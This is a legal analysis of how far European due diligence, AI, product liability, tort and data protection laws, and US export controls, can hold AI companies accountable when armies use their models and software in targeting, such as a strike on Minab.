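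## Do Europe's due diligence laws cover military uses of AI?

European due diligence laws cover very little of what armies do with AI. They require large companies to look for abuses connected with their business, as Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle suggested. The most important is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), which does not yet bind any company. It sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so companies will deal with 27 national versions.

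### What companies will have to do

The CSDDD divides human rights due diligence into stages. A company first adopts a policy that includes a code of conduct for itself, its subsidiaries and its business partners. It must then identify harm, using information it can reasonably obtain to find where in its business abuses are most likely and most severe, and examine those areas in depth. If it cannot address every problem at once, it starts with the most severe and most likely.

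Next, the company must *prevent* the harm it has found or should have found. It may need to draw up a plan with deadlines, obtain promises from partners and check that they keep them, or change its own design and distribution practices. If the abuse is already happening, the company must *end* it, or at least reduce it. As a last resort, it must stop signing new contracts with the partner and suspend the existing one, but only where the law governing that contract allows suspension. American law would normally govern a contract with the Pentagon. The company also need not suspend if doing so would clearly cause worse harm, and it risks no fine for continuing the contract while it can reasonably expect its plan to work. The 2024 version of the law would have required companies to terminate some relationships over severe abuses, but a 2026 amendment reduced that to suspension.

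A company that caused harm, alone or jointly with others, must remedy it, for instance by paying compensation. If only its partner caused the harm, the company may provide a remedy but is not required to.

The company must also *consult* the people whose rights its products, services or operations could directly affect. A military supplier could hardly interview families who live near future targets, but the directive lets a company consult experts instead when it cannot reasonably consult the people themselves. Those affected can complain to the company and are entitled to meet its representatives about severe harm. The company must also *monitor* whether its measures work, at least every five years (originally every twelve months) and whenever new risks appear.

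All these duties require companies to try to prevent harm, but not necessarily to succeed. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)71* (2024) reproduces the official reasons for the directive, according to which a company may be unable to stop harm that results from state intervention. An air strike is an example.

Each member state will appoint an independent supervisory authority. The authority in the country where a non-European company has a branch will supervise it. If the company has no branch or has several, the authority in the country where it earns most of its EU revenue will do so. Authorities can demand information, inspect premises, order a company to change its conduct, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $282 billion, so its maximum fine would have been around $8.5 billion.

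Anyone with objective reasons to suspect a breach can report it to any of these authorities, which must assess the report and explain the result. The directive does not require the person to live in Europe, so a parent in Minab could file a report. Someone with a legitimate interest in the case can also ask a court to review the authority's decision. The 2026 amendment removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, which leaves damages to national law.

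### Which AI companies are large enough

*Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sharply narrowed the scope of the CSDDD. The 2024 text covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. The thresholds are now more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. The law covers a non-EU company if it earns more than €1.5 billion inside the EU, however many people it employs. A parent company can qualify on its whole group's figures, and the company or group must meet the test in two consecutive years.

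Member states must pass laws implementing the CSDDD by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029, so it will not apply to anything a company did before the Minab strike. Current accounts are only a guide to which companies will be covered, because the test will use figures from later in the decade.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are almost certainly among the companies covered. Amazon reported about $41 billion of sales in Germany alone in 2024. Alphabet had about $102 billion of revenue that year in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and nearly half of Microsoft's revenue comes from outside the United States.

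Palantir probably falls outside the EU's due diligence directive on recent figures. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $2.9 billion, two-thirds of it from the United States, so it earned less than $1 billion elsewhere. It is growing fast enough that this could change by 2029.

It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic are covered. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it would have met the threshold if roughly 13% of its sales were in the EU. Neither company's European share is clear, but Anthropic's sales have grown so quickly that it may well qualify by the time the duties begin. Mistral, a French model developer, and Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, are clearly below the threshold because both employ far fewer than 5,000 people.

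On these figures, the CSDDD would bind the cloud hosts and perhaps the model developers, but not the integrator that built Maven. It may still affect smaller firms, because a large European arms manufacturer that buys Helsing's software would have to check Helsing as a supplier.

### Suppliers, distributors and customers

Apart from its own operations and those of its subsidiaries, a company must look for harm only in what the directive calls its *chain of activities*, which has two very unequal parts.

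On the supply side, the chain covers business partners' activities that help produce the company's goods or services, including design, manufacture, the supply of parts and product development. On the sales side, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a *product* for the company or on its behalf, so it does not include the customer's use. According to the official reasons, the chain also excludes all downstream partners connected with a company's *services*.

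Under the directive, an AI developer must check whether the contractors who label its training data pay their workers fairly. If it bought a targeting model that another firm had trained on private phone calls, it would have to consider the right to privacy, which the directive protects. But it would have no duty to check whether an army used the finished model to bomb a school, because the army is not distributing the model.

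Integrators do not fit clearly into these categories. A reseller that passes on a developer's software is a distributor, but an integrator such as Palantir builds the developer's model into its own system and sells that system for its own profit, so it probably does not act on the developer's behalf. A model looks like a product if the developer copies it onto a military network, and like a service if customers reach it remotely. This distinction decides whether the developer must check its distributors, but the chain it must check does not extend to the customer's attacks in either case.

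### When the company runs the model itself

The limits on the chain of activities do not apply to a company's *own operations*. Suppose an army sends intelligence files to a model running in the developer's own data centre, and the model returns a ranked list of buildings. If the army strikes those buildings and kills civilians, did the deaths arise from the developer's own operations?

The directive does not define a company's "own operations", but there is a respectable argument that the term covers running an AI model, since the developer does this as part of its business and no other firm does it on its behalf. A company must consult people whom its services could directly affect, which would make little sense if it never had to consider the effects of a service. It may also have to change its design practices, and the directive recognises harm that a company and its partner cause jointly.

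The argument against counting every effect of a service as part of the provider's own operations is that legislators deliberately left service customers out. The Commission's 2022 proposal used the broader term "value chain", but member states' governments insisted on the narrower "chain of activities". Excluding customers would achieve almost nothing if those effects counted anyway. An officer's decision to attack is also hard to describe as part of a software company's operations.

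The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail where the developer only supplies a general service and a customer misuses it. The broader reading has a better chance where the company's own actions cause the harm, such as switching off a safeguard for a military customer or assigning its engineers to produce target lists. The Commission must publish guidelines by 26 July 2027 that cover risks in conflict-affected areas. These may settle some of the uncertainty, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

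Even the broader reading might not cover Palantir, the company that knows most about Claude's military use. If the duty depends on who runs the servers, it would have fallen on Amazon. The directive also exempts business partners from disclosing classified information, so a company that asked a military customer about its targets would have no right to an answer.

### Are deaths in war among the protected rights?

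The annex to the CSDDD lists the rights the directive covers, beginning with the right to life under Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on those rights. It gives the example of a company's security guards killing someone because the company failed to train or control them, but the wording allows for other cases.

Article 6 forbids arbitrary killing. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in war are arbitrary. The UN committee that oversees the treaty takes a similar approach, and in 2018 listed indiscriminate attacks and failures to take precautions among violations of the right to life. A death in war can therefore fall within the annex if the attack was unlawful. The United States has long denied that the treaty binds it outside its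 own territory, but this would not be a very strong argument for an American company, because the directive uses the treaty to define the harm that companies must look for, not to judge the United States.

The directive's annex omits the law of war. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position included the four Geneva Conventions, the core treaties on protecting people in war, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Arms and conflict affected areas in the corporate sustainable due diligence directive*. The final text does not list them, so a claimant has to invoke the same rules through the right to life.

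The annex also includes the Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose Article 38 obliges states to respect the rules of war that protect children. Most of the dead at Minab were children. But the annex does not list Article 38 individually, and unlisted rights count only if a company is capable of abusing them, the abuse directly harms a protected interest, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. The first condition is hard to meet because Article 38 addresses governments.

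A family could probably show that an unlawful strike violated a right protected by the directive's annex. It would be harder to connect the strike to a part of the company's business that falls within the directive's definition of the chain of activities.

### The exemption for arms and dual-use products

The narrow downstream part of the chain excludes the distribution, transport and storage of weapons and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) once a state has authorised their export.

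In February 2025, IPIS, a Belgian research group that studies the arms trade, published *Due diligence in the arms sector*, which argues that this exemption is less clear-cut than it appears. The analysis warns that the vague wording could lead some countries to apply stricter rules than others, and urges governments to extend the duty to the sale and use of arms.

The exemption has limits. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) accepts that it does not apply to an arms company's own operations or its suppliers. Distribution remains subject to due diligence until the export is authorised, and a sale to a company's own national army involves no export. According to the official reasons, the exemption refers to export controls by an EU member state. An American firm that ships targeting software from Virginia under an American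 licence may therefore be unable to rely on it, although its customers' use of the software would still fall outside the chain of activities.

One argument for the exemption is that governments already assess the risks of military exports. Before they license an arms export, EU states have to consider human rights in the receiving country and the risk to regional peace, and under the dual-use rules they are also meant to consider serious violations of the law of war. The Commission calls the defence industry highly regulated and says close supervision by officials is an important part of addressing the harm its products may do. It also cites Russia's war against Ukraine and the right of states to defend themselves. A more practical argument is that governments have intelligence about foreign armies that companies lack, and that it is awkward for a company to overrule a foreign policy decision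 an elected government has already made.

Campaigners reply that a licence does not replace the company's own responsibility. A joint statement by non-governmental organisations, Swedwatch's *The directive must fully cover the arms sector*, argues that state controls often fail to prevent abuses and that international standards give companies a separate duty to respect human rights. The Commission's notice unintentionally gives them some support. It says that enforcement of export controls relies on due diligence by industry, which weakens the case for exempting companies on the grounds that governments already carry out checks.

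Software makes this weakness worse because a developer can change a targeting system every week, whereas a licensed rifle will be much the same in ten years. The Minab strike, in which the American military used software from American companies, also required no European export license, so the argument that export licensing fills the gap does not apply to it.

Removing the exemption would still do little for victims of a strike. It would restore duties concerning distributors, such as a dealer who diverts drones to a militia, but an army's use of the product would remain outside the chain of activities that companies must check, as customers' use does in every other industry.

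IPIS recommends that individual member states go further than EU law, but the 2026 amendment makes this harder. It extends the list of provisions from which national laws may not diverge, including the duty to identify harm. Member states may still make rules for specific products, services or situations, but the amendment's official reasons rule out regulating due diligence across an entire sector. A law on the whole arms industry would therefore be open to legal challenge, while a narrower one on targeting software sold to armed forces would be more likely to survive one.

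### France, Germany and Norway

Until 2029, only national due diligence laws apply to companies. France passed the first general one in 2017. Its duty of vigilance law covers companies based in France that, counting their subsidiaries, have at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious human rights violations resulting from their own activities and those of companies they control and established subcontractors and suppliers. No regulator supervises them, but anyone with a legal interest can send a company formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order it to comply.

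The French law does not mention customers either, but it covers violations resulting from a company's *own activities*. Kenyan and French organisations relied on that wording in 2022 when they sued Idemia, a French maker of biometric equipment that the Kenyan government had used to register its population for a digital identity scheme. They argued that Idemia's plan had ignored the risk that the scheme would exclude minorities and expose people's data. Idemia settled after mediation and agreed to improve its plan, so no court decided whether the law covers a government's use of a company's product. A claim over military AI could use the same argument against Thales, a large French defence company, but not against Mistral, which is too small for the law to apply.

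Germany's supply chain act took effect in 2023 and since 2024 has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. It mainly covers direct suppliers, and covers more distant ones when a company learns of a likely violation. The supply chain ends with delivery to the customer. Unlike the CSDDD, the act defines a company's own business area, which includes providing services and commercially exploiting products anywhere in the world. This would make it easier than under the CSDDD to argue that running a model for an army falls within that area. The act also has a catch-all clause for particularly serious and obviously unlawful violations of protected rights.

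Two things limit the German act's value to foreign victims. It covers a foreign company's German subsidiary or branch but not necessarily the parent, and the subsidiary may have nothing to do with the parent's contracts with the US government. Enforcement is also weakening. The federal agency BAFA can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover. In September 2025, however, the government moved to abolish the annual reports that companies must send to BAFA and to limit fines to serious breaches, while keeping the due diligence duties.

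Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, has far lower thresholds. It covers companies that meet two of three conditions: 50 full-time employees, 70 million kroner in revenue, or 35 million kroner in assets. Foreign companies count if they sell in Norway and pay tax there. The act is closely based on international guidelines and requires companies to assess harm they have caused or contributed to, as well as harm linked to them through suppliers and business partners. Its definition of business partners excludes customers, so a family would again have to show that the company itself contributed to the harm.

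Norway's Transparency Act is unusual in letting anyone write to a company and ask how it deals with actual or potential harm. The company normally has three weeks to answer. It can refuse vague or unreasonable requests and protect trade secrets, but it must still disclose actual human rights harm that it knows about. Information that Norway has classified is exempt. A cloud provider would probably give a general answer to a question about its military customers, but asking is free, and a misleading reply could lead to action by the Consumer Authority, which enforces the act.

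All three laws may become narrower as the CSDDD takes effect. The 2024 directive barred states from using it as a reason to weaken existing protection. The amended version keeps that rule in principle but lets states align older due diligence laws with the directive, particularly in scope. France and Germany could therefore raise their thresholds to the European level. FIDH's *Transposition guide for the CSDDD* notes that the directive also concerns Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take part in the EU's single market.

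### The AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The legislators reasoned that defence is a matter for member states and that public international law is the better framework for lethal force.

Because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, the act still applies to a system sold to both hospitals and armies, and to a military system that someone later uses for civilian policing. The exclusion also refers to AI *systems*, whereas the act has separate rules for general-purpose *models* such as Claude or GPT. Developers that offer the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, even if they also sell to armed forces. A regulator could ask them about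 dangerous capabilities, but would learn little under these rules about how an army chose a target.

Removing the exclusion would not have helped the Minab families. The act applies to AI that is supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there. American software used to plan an American strike on Iran meets none of these conditions.

### Standards without penalties

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the broadest rules but also the weakest, because they are not binding. They apply to every business, including arms companies, as Global Rights Compliance (2025) stresses. Arms companies have sometimes argued that the principles do not suit an industry so closely tied to governments.

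The Guiding Principles cover what the CSDDD leaves out. They ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to abuses, and to try to prevent abuses directly linked to their products or services through a business relationship, even if the companies did not contribute to them. The official commentary includes relationships with state bodies, so a military customer counts. It adds that companies operating in armed conflicts should respect international humanitarian law. Under these principles, an integrator whose software helped an army select a school as a target should use its influence over the army, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

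The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, has similar guidelines for multinational companies. They are also voluntary for companies, but each government that adopts them must run an office, called a National Contact Point, that handles complaints. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain, and the office usually offers mediation. If mediation fails, some offices publish findings about the company's conduct. The American office offers mediation and recommendations but does not decide whether a company has broken the guidelines, so a complaint there against Palantir or Anthropic would not produce a ruling.

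Britain's office issued such findings about Gamma International, a British company that sold FinFisher, a program for secretly monitoring phones and computers. In February 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the office, alleging that Bahrain had used FinFisher against pro-democracy activists. Gamma did not take a constructive part in the process. In early 2015 the office published its finding that Gamma had fallen short of the guidelines because it had no adequate human rights policy or due diligence. It could not establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it did not uphold the allegation that the company was responsible for what happened to the activists. It recommended that Gamma change its practices, but it had no power to fine the company or compensate anyone.

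## Can foreign civilians claim damages in European courts?

Foreign civilians seeking compensation in Europe have to go through the ordinary civil courts, which are open to them. Judges in EU countries must hear claims against a company based there, wherever the harm happened. They have heard claims over oil spills in Nigeria and a factory fire in Karachi. But they usually apply the law of the country where people were hurt, so a family from Minab could have to argue its case under Iranian law in Paris or Berlin. No European court appears to have decided a damages claim against a software company over a military strike.

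### The liability article that the EU deleted

The CSDDD, as adopted in 2024, would have given victims a European claim for damages. Under Article 29, a company was liable if it deliberately or negligently broke its duties to prevent or end abuses and the breach caused damage, but not if its business partners alone had caused it. Victims could recover full compensation but not punitive damages. According to *EP's First Reading on the Proposal* (2025), from EAPIL, a European association of private international lawyers, member states also had to let trade unions and NGOs sue on victims' behalf, and to apply their own liability rules even where a foreign country's law would otherwise govern the case.

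That last clause was the most valuable for people hurt outside Europe. But the article would have helped victims of military AI less than victims of a mine or a clothing factory, because an army's use of a product lies outside the chain of activities. A victim's family would have had to show that the strike arose from the company's own operations.

The 2026 amendment deleted the conditions for liability, the clause on unions and NGOs, and the override of foreign law. The final text, the European Union's *PE-CONS 66/25* (2026), justifies the deletions by subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to member states what they can do well enough themselves. *Smoke Out of the Building*, from the Portuguese research centre NOVA BHRE, objects that 27 separate national regimes will create uncertainty for companies as well as victims.

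Under what remains of Article 29, a country whose own law holds a company liable for a due diligence failure must ensure full compensation, allow at least five years to sue, keep costs from being prohibitive, and let judges order the company to disclose evidence. National law determines whether a company is liable at all, as the law firm Eubelius notes in *Omnibus I Package* (2026), and countries already differ on this. France's vigilance law makes companies pay for harm that proper vigilance would have avoided, whereas breaching Germany's supply chain act creates no civil liability. According to the amendment's official reasons, a country may still let NGOs sue and make its rules override foreign law. Each government has until July 2028 to decide.

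Lawyers disagree about whether the EU might bring back the liability article. EAPIL says that a review clause requires the Commission to reassess the need for EU-level liability, while Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* says that the liability regime was removed "with no review mechanism". The final text partly supports both views. By 26 July 2031 the Commission must report on how well national enforcement protects the people affected, and it may propose new legislation, but the clause does not mention civil liability. Shift, a non-profit that works on business and human rights, reports that the Danish government, which chaired the negotiations, said the review would consider whether a common liability regime is needed. The Commission could comply with the text without acting on this political assurance.

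### Which companies a European court can reach

The EU's main law on jurisdiction, the Brussels I Regulation (current version 2012), lets claimants of any nationality sue a company in the EU country where it has its registered office, central administration or principal place of business. In *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), which concerned a holiday accident in Jamaica, the EU's Court of Justice held that a judge cannot turn such a case away because a court outside the EU would be more suitable. A foreign family could therefore sue Mistral in France or Helsing in Germany as of right.

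A company might object that bombing is an act of state and that the regulation covers only civil and commercial matters. The Court of Justice did exclude claims against Germany over a wartime massacre in Greece, in *Lechouritou* (2007). But in *Rina* (2020), relatives of passengers who drowned when a ferry sank in the Red Sea had sued the private Italian companies that certified the ship on Panama's behalf. The Court held that the case was a civil matter as long as the companies had not exercised public powers themselves. Selling software to an army seems further from public power than certifying ships for a government.

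Jurisdiction over an American parent company is harder to establish. Under Brussels I, each country mostly applies its own rules to companies from outside the EU. Dutch courts can add a foreign company to a case against a Dutch one if the two claims are closely connected. German courts can hear a claim against a foreign company with assets in Germany only if the dispute has some other link to the country. The Netherlands and a few other states also accept cases that the claimant can't reasonably bring anywhere else, but Palantir or Anthropic would answer that the family can sue in the United States.

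Suing a European subsidiary avoids the jurisdiction problem, but the subsidiary is a separate company and is not liable for its parent's contracts. An Irish sales office that never dealt with the Pentagon, for example, has not wronged the family. The claim is much stronger if the subsidiary itself ran the servers or employed the engineers.

### Whose law applies

The Rome II Regulation of 2007 determines which law governs a tort claim in the courts of every EU country except Denmark. The general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the company made all its decisions elsewhere. For Minab that means Iranian law, including its official tariff for a death, which an American company might also rely on. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

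The exceptions are narrow. A judge can apply another country's law if the case is manifestly more closely connected with it, and can refuse to apply a foreign rule that clearly offends the public policy of the court's own country. Courts must also take account, where appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the company acted, so a French developer's breach of French standards could be evidence of carelessness even in a case under Iranian law. A clause like the one the EU has just deleted would have overridden the Iranian rules altogether.

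The governing law also decides which relatives can claim and how long they have. After a 2012 fire killed more than 250 people at a garment factory in Karachi, a survivor and three bereaved relatives sued KiK, a German discount chain that was the factory's main customer, in 2015. The regional court in Dortmund accepted the case and granted legal aid, but in 2019 it dismissed the claims because Pakistani law had allowed only two years. A Minab family might not face this obstacle, since Iran largely abandoned general time limits for civil claims after the 1979 revolution.

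Legal aid matters because in most European countries the loser pays part of the winner's costs. Lawyers also have less reason to take a risky case than in the United States, where contingency fees are common and juries can award punitive damages. If the court calculates compensation by Iranian standards, the award may not cover the cost of proving the case. Claimants can spread that cost by suing together, and Dutch law has let foundations claim damages for a whole group since 2020. But a group action must have a sufficient connection with the Netherlands, which is hard to show when all the victims live in Iran.

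### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on strict product liability. It covers products first supplied or used in the EU from 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

The directive entitles "any natural person" to compensation, which could include foreign civilians, and it does not exclude military products. But it applies only to products that have reached the EU market, so it does not apply if Central Command used a copy of Maven that Palantir supplied in the United States. NATO bought a version for its command in Belgium in 2025, but that sale probably does not bring every other copy under European law.

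Suppose a company sells targeting software to the Dutch army in 2027, and a Dutch strike in Iraq then kills civilians because the software mislabelled a building. The software was supplied in the EU, and the EU's product liability directive does not require victims to live there. The remaining obstacle is Rome II, the EU regulation that determines which country's law applies. For products, it selects the first of these countries in which the product was marketed: the victim's home country, the country where someone acquired the product, or the country where the damage occurred. Nobody marketed the software in Iraq, so Dutch law should apply, including the Dutch version of the directive. However, the regulation does not specify whose purchase counts when the victim is a bystander, and no court seems to have decided the point for a weapon or a military system.

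A claimant who gets that far has several advantages over a family suing in the United States:

- The claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The company must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and if it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut the presumption.
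- Someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim. A careless commander would not cut the family's award, although the company could still argue that the commander alone caused the deaths.

Military secrecy would hinder the disclosure rule, as it would an American lawsuit. The directive doesn't specify whether an integrator that withholds classified logs to obey a secrecy law has failed to disclose them. Judges must weigh the interests of third parties and protect confidential information, so many would probably hesitate to presume a defect only because the logs were withheld.

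The parties would also dispute whether the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Software that is supposed to distinguish barracks from schools is more likely to meet this test than a missile, which nobody expects to be safe for its target. The company could cite *Krone* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the company might argue the same about a mistaken target recommendation. The family would reply that their claim concerns the program that generated the recommendation, and that the new directive expressly covers software.

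The model developer also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger system or from the integrator's instructions, so the integrator alone would often face the claim. Claimants must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and normally within ten years of the product reaching the market.

The EU has no equivalent for claims based on fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made such claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports. Foreign victims of war lost little by this, because the proposal's disclosure rules covered systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and that act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

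### Parent companies and the people their subsidiaries harm

Most European damages cases over foreign harm have accused a parent company of failing to control a subsidiary. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers alleged that waste from a copper mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court let them sue the mine's British parent along with the Zambian company. It held that a parent's duty of care depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

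The same court applied this approach in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), a claim by Nigerian communities over oil spills. It criticised the lower courts for holding something close to a trial, without the parent company's internal documents, to decide whether the case could go ahead. In June 2025 the High Court rejected Shell's attempt to have much of the case thrown out as too late. A full trial is due in 2027, more than a decade after the claim began.

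English judges have since gone beyond preliminary questions. In November 2025 the High Court held the mining company BHP liable for the 2015 collapse of a dam in Brazil that belonged to a joint venture it half owned. The judge applied Brazilian law, which imposes strict liability on polluters, and also found BHP negligent. The case shows that a European court can decide a very large claim under foreign law, but the judge relied on a Brazilian environmental rule that has no counterpart for air strikes.

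Dutch courts have also been willing to find a parent company responsible. Four Nigerian farmers and the campaign group Milieudefensie sued Shell in 2008 over leaking pipelines. In 2021 the appeal court in The Hague held the Nigerian subsidiary liable for damage at two sites and ordered it and its parent to fit a leak detection system at one of them. Shell agreed in 2022 to pay €15 million without admitting liability.

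Esther Kiobel was less successful. After the US Supreme Court rejected her Alien Tort Statute claim in 2013, she and three other widows sued Shell in The Hague over their husbands' executions. The court accepted jurisdiction in 2019 but dismissed the case in 2022 because the widows had not proved that Shell helped to bribe witnesses. Kiobel had tried to get Shell's documents from its American lawyers under a US statute that lets courts order evidence for foreign proceedings. An appeals court in New York refused, mainly to protect the confidentiality of papers that Shell had handed over for the American case. A family suing a European integrator could use the same statute to request documents from the company's American partners, but could not obtain classified ones.

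In France, victims can claim damages for a breach of the vigilance law under ordinary tort rules, so they must prove a fault, a loss and a causal link. Such claims have been few and slow. Former workers at a Turkish factory sued the cosmetics group Yves Rocher in 2022, and a group of Ugandans sued TotalEnergies in 2023 over an oil project. In the better-known La Poste case, the Paris appeal court confirmed in June 2025 that the postal company's vigilance plan was inadequate, but the ruling did not compensate anyone. Lawyers dispute whether the vigilance law overrides the foreign law that Rome II would otherwise apply.

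An AI company does not own the army that uses its software, so none of these cases fits exactly. The reasoning in *Vedanta* may still help, because it depends more on what a company did than on what it owned. An integrator whose engineers sit with targeting staff and advise them has intervened in the activity far more than one that only delivers a program. A closer comparison is *Begum v Maran* (2021), where a worker fell to his death while breaking up an oil tanker on a beach in Bangladesh. His widow sued a British company that had helped arrange the ship's sale, alleging that it knew the buyer would send the ship to a dangerous yard. The English Court of Appeal thought the claim unusual but allowed it to proceed because the company might have helped create the danger.

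English judges are also wary of condemning an ally's military operations. Noor Khan's father died in an American drone strike in Pakistan in 2011, and Khan asked the English courts to rule on whether British officials could lawfully share intelligence for such strikes. The Court of Appeal refused in 2014 because a ruling would in effect have passed judgment on the United States. Three years later, in *Belhaj v Straw*, the Supreme Court let a Libyan dissident sue British officials for allegedly helping other states to abduct and torture him. A software company sued over a mistaken strike would cite Khan's case, since torture is easier to condemn than a mistake.

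### Surveillance data stored in Europe

Data protection law avoids many of these problems because claims under it depend on what a company did with people's information rather than on whether an attack was lawful. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company's European establishment processes personal data, wherever the people concerned live, so it protects Palestinians whose data a European subsidiary handles.

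In *When Data Retention Kills Civilians*, Katsoni (2026) recounts reports that an Israeli intelligence unit stored huge quantities of intercepted Palestinian communications on Microsoft servers, many of them in the Netherlands and Ireland. The data was reportedly used in detentions and in targeting decisions that killed civilians. Microsoft, which later cut off some of the unit's services, says it has found no evidence that its technology harmed civilians.

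In December 2025 the campaign group Ekō and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about Microsoft. Their complaint included internal Microsoft files, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025). They cited employees' allegations that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, and asked the regulator to investigate and to stop any unlawful processing (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025)). Microsoft told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that its customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to move it, and that the move had not impeded Microsoft's investigation. The Irish regulator, which is Microsoft's lead data protection regulator in the EU, told AFP (2025) that the complaint was "currently under assessment".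 It does not seem to have announced a decision in the year since.

The use of European servers helps the complaint less than it might seem. Under the GDPR, the *controller* decides why and how to use data, and the *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. Israel's military was the controller, and a foreign body does not come under the GDPR merely by renting European servers. Microsoft was the processor, with narrower duties, such as keeping data secure and warning the customer if an instruction breaks the law. But European regulators have said in joint guidance that the EU must not become a "data haven" for processing that raises unacceptable ethical issues. The Irish case could show whether that statement has any force.

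People whose data a processor mishandles can also sue it for compensation in a country where it has an establishment, without waiting for the regulator. They would have to show that the processor broke one of its own duties and that this caused their loss. Distress at being spied on can in principle count as a loss, but linking a death to a particular stored phone call would raise all the problems of proof that a family from Minab faces. The Minab families could not bring such a claim, because an outdated entry about a building is not personal data.

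On 7 December 2026 Ekō and a Dutch organisation, the Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to act over Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to travel, work or get medical care. The groups say technical logs show Microsoft servers at Middenmeer running the app's monitoring and authentication functions, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the records and also found a direct connection. The Israeli unit that operates the app calls it entirely voluntary, and Microsoft says it will answer any questions from regulators, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). The most serious breaches of the GDPR carry fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover,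 but that money would go to the state, not to the people whose data Microsoft held.

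## What do export controls require of AI developers?

Export controls require an AI developer to get its government's permission before it sends certain software or expertise to foreigners. Governments use these controls mainly to keep military technology away from rivals, but many must also consider whether the buyer is likely to break the laws of war. Officials decide before the sale, so they don't need proof that the software caused a death.

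### Lists, licences and end uses

Governments publish lists of the goods, software and technology they control, and exporters have to work out whether their products are on them. A company with a listed product applies for a licence, naming the customer and the intended use. Officials can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Many sales need no individual application, because general licences and exemptions cover routine exports to friendly countries.

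An end-use control restricts an export because of what the buyer will do with the item, even if the item is on no control list. It normally takes effect when the government warns the exporter about a sale, or when the exporter knows of the forbidden use. Under the American rules on dual-use items, an exporter knows of a use if it is aware that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate failure to ask questions. Ignorance is therefore a weaker defense under these rules than against a claim for aiding and abetting, for which *Taamneh* requires conscious participation.

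A wilful violation of the American dual-use rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is more. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The money goes to the government, and neither American nor EU export law gives a share of a penalty to people injured by the exported item.

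### American arms rules

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. The list includes fire control systems and some military command systems but has no general entry for AI. According to JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, lawyers therefore have to ask whether a model is itself a "defense article", whether its code, architecture or training data are controlled "technical data", and whether helping a foreigner to train or integrate it is a "defense service".

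Under the ITAR, the buyer's intended use does not by itself determine whether a product is a defence article, so a language model that a company sells to banks does not become one because an army also buys it. The regulations do cover a model specially designed for a listed targeting system, because they treat software directly related to a listed item much as they treat its blueprints.

Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on a narrower set of examples, can move a model from the first group to the second. A developer that fine-tuned its model on a foreign army's target reports for use in that army's fire control system would probably need approval both to do this work and to export the new weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

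Helping foreigners to design, modify, operate or use defence articles needs its own approval, whether the help is given in the United States or abroad. eCFR's *Defense service* classes this help as a defence service, along with training foreign forces. A company normally drafts an agreement with its customer and submits it to the State Department before starting. It needs approval even if it relies only on published information, because the rule covers the help itself.

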